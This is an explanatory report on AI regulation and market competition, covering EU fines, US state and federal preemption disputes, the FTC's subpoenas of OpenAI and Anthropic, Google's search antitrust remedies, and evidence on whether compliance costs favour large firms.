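EU rules require developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission can demand information, test models and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with a turnover of €300 billion, the maximum is €9 billion. Established firms therefore face the largest possible fines, but an investigation may take up a larger share of a small developer's time.

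The US government has mostly tried to prevent state AI rules. An executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and a White House proposal in March 2026 sought a light national standard. Neither was a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The revised FRONTIER Act would let states keep stricter rules than the federal ones, according to a summary released in November.

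Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, argues that inconsistent state laws are especially costly for smaller businesses. Keith (2026) reports this claim in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* but gives no figures to support it. The claim is plausible for laws that apply to every company, but it is a weak objection to rules like Illinois's, which don't require audits of developers with less than $500 million in revenue.

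The FTC's inquiry mainly targets the two new leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic. By autumn 2026 the agency had subpoenaed both for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and marketing. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency was looking into possible violations of consumer protection law. Such an inquiry can lead to penalties and new obligations, but it is not meant to reduce a company's market share. More pressure may follow in January 2027, when Democrats, who promised to investigate AI companies, take control of both houses of Congress.

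### Google's search monopoly and AI

Antitrust remedies could help competitors more, because they can transfer some of a leader's advantages to them. In August 2024 a US judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default. A year later he barred Google from exclusive distribution deals, including for Gemini, and ordered it to share some search data and results with competitors, but he declined to make it sell its Chrome browser.

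AI companies can benefit from the remedies, but perhaps less than they hoped. *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the technical committee overseeing the remedies said generative AI companies could receive Google's results while being barred from using them for grounding. A grounded chatbot bases its answer on documents it has retrieved, which makes the answer more current and easier to check. Without grounding, a competitor could presumably show Google's links beside its chatbot's answer but could not use them to write it.

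Google may also keep paying for default positions, as long as the deals are not exclusive. State governments have asked an appeals court to ban these payments, warning that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with money from its old monopoly (Dreid, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google replies that the case punishes dominance it earned. Default payments could matter for AI assistants too, because many people may never change the one on their phone.

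In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open features of Android phones to competing AI assistants, including voice activation and permission to act in other apps. It also required Google to share anonymised search data with AI services that include a search function. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) reports that Google has appealed against both decisions and asked for interim relief.

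These remedies would probably weaken Google but might not help newcomers compete at the frontier. OpenAI already has hundreds of millions of users and could make good use of Google's data and better placement on Android phones. A small developer would gain the same rights but would still need billions of dollars to build a competitive model.

### Whether any of this has changed who competes

Nobody appears to have shown that the cost of complying with AI rules has kept a developer from reaching the frontier or driven one away from it. The rules are too new for a good test, and the first deadlines under the White House accord fall at the end of December 2026. Competition continued after California's law took effect in January 2026. By July, several developers outside the top three were close behind the leader, but xAI was the only young American company among them, so this is little evidence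 about newcomers in the United States.

Better evidence comes from privacy law. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, examines websites after the EU's data protection rules took effect in 2018. Websites soon used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors, and concentration among those suppliers rose by 17 per cent. Google was one of the companies that gained share. Regulation can therefore favour large firms even if nobody designed it to. However, those rules applied to companies of every size, while the main American AI rules exempt small ones. Compliance would also be a small part of an AI developer's costs. A bill of $20 million a year would be 1 per cent of the budget of a company that spends $2 billion on a model.

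There is also no evidence that antitrust remedies have changed who leads in AI. The search remedies have hardly begun. *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (Koenig, 2026) reports that Mehta said on 30 October 2026 that he was increasingly concerned about delays in preparing them. *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the appeals court will hear arguments in January 2027. The government filed the case more than six years before that date, and the lead in AI has changed hands repeatedly since the filing.

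Even after the remedies take effect, it will be hard to prove what they changed. In a separate case, consumers claimed that Google's default agreements had held back innovation in search. Judge Rita Lin dismissed their claims because the consumers offered no evidence that better search engines would have been available without the agreements, according to The Legal 500.
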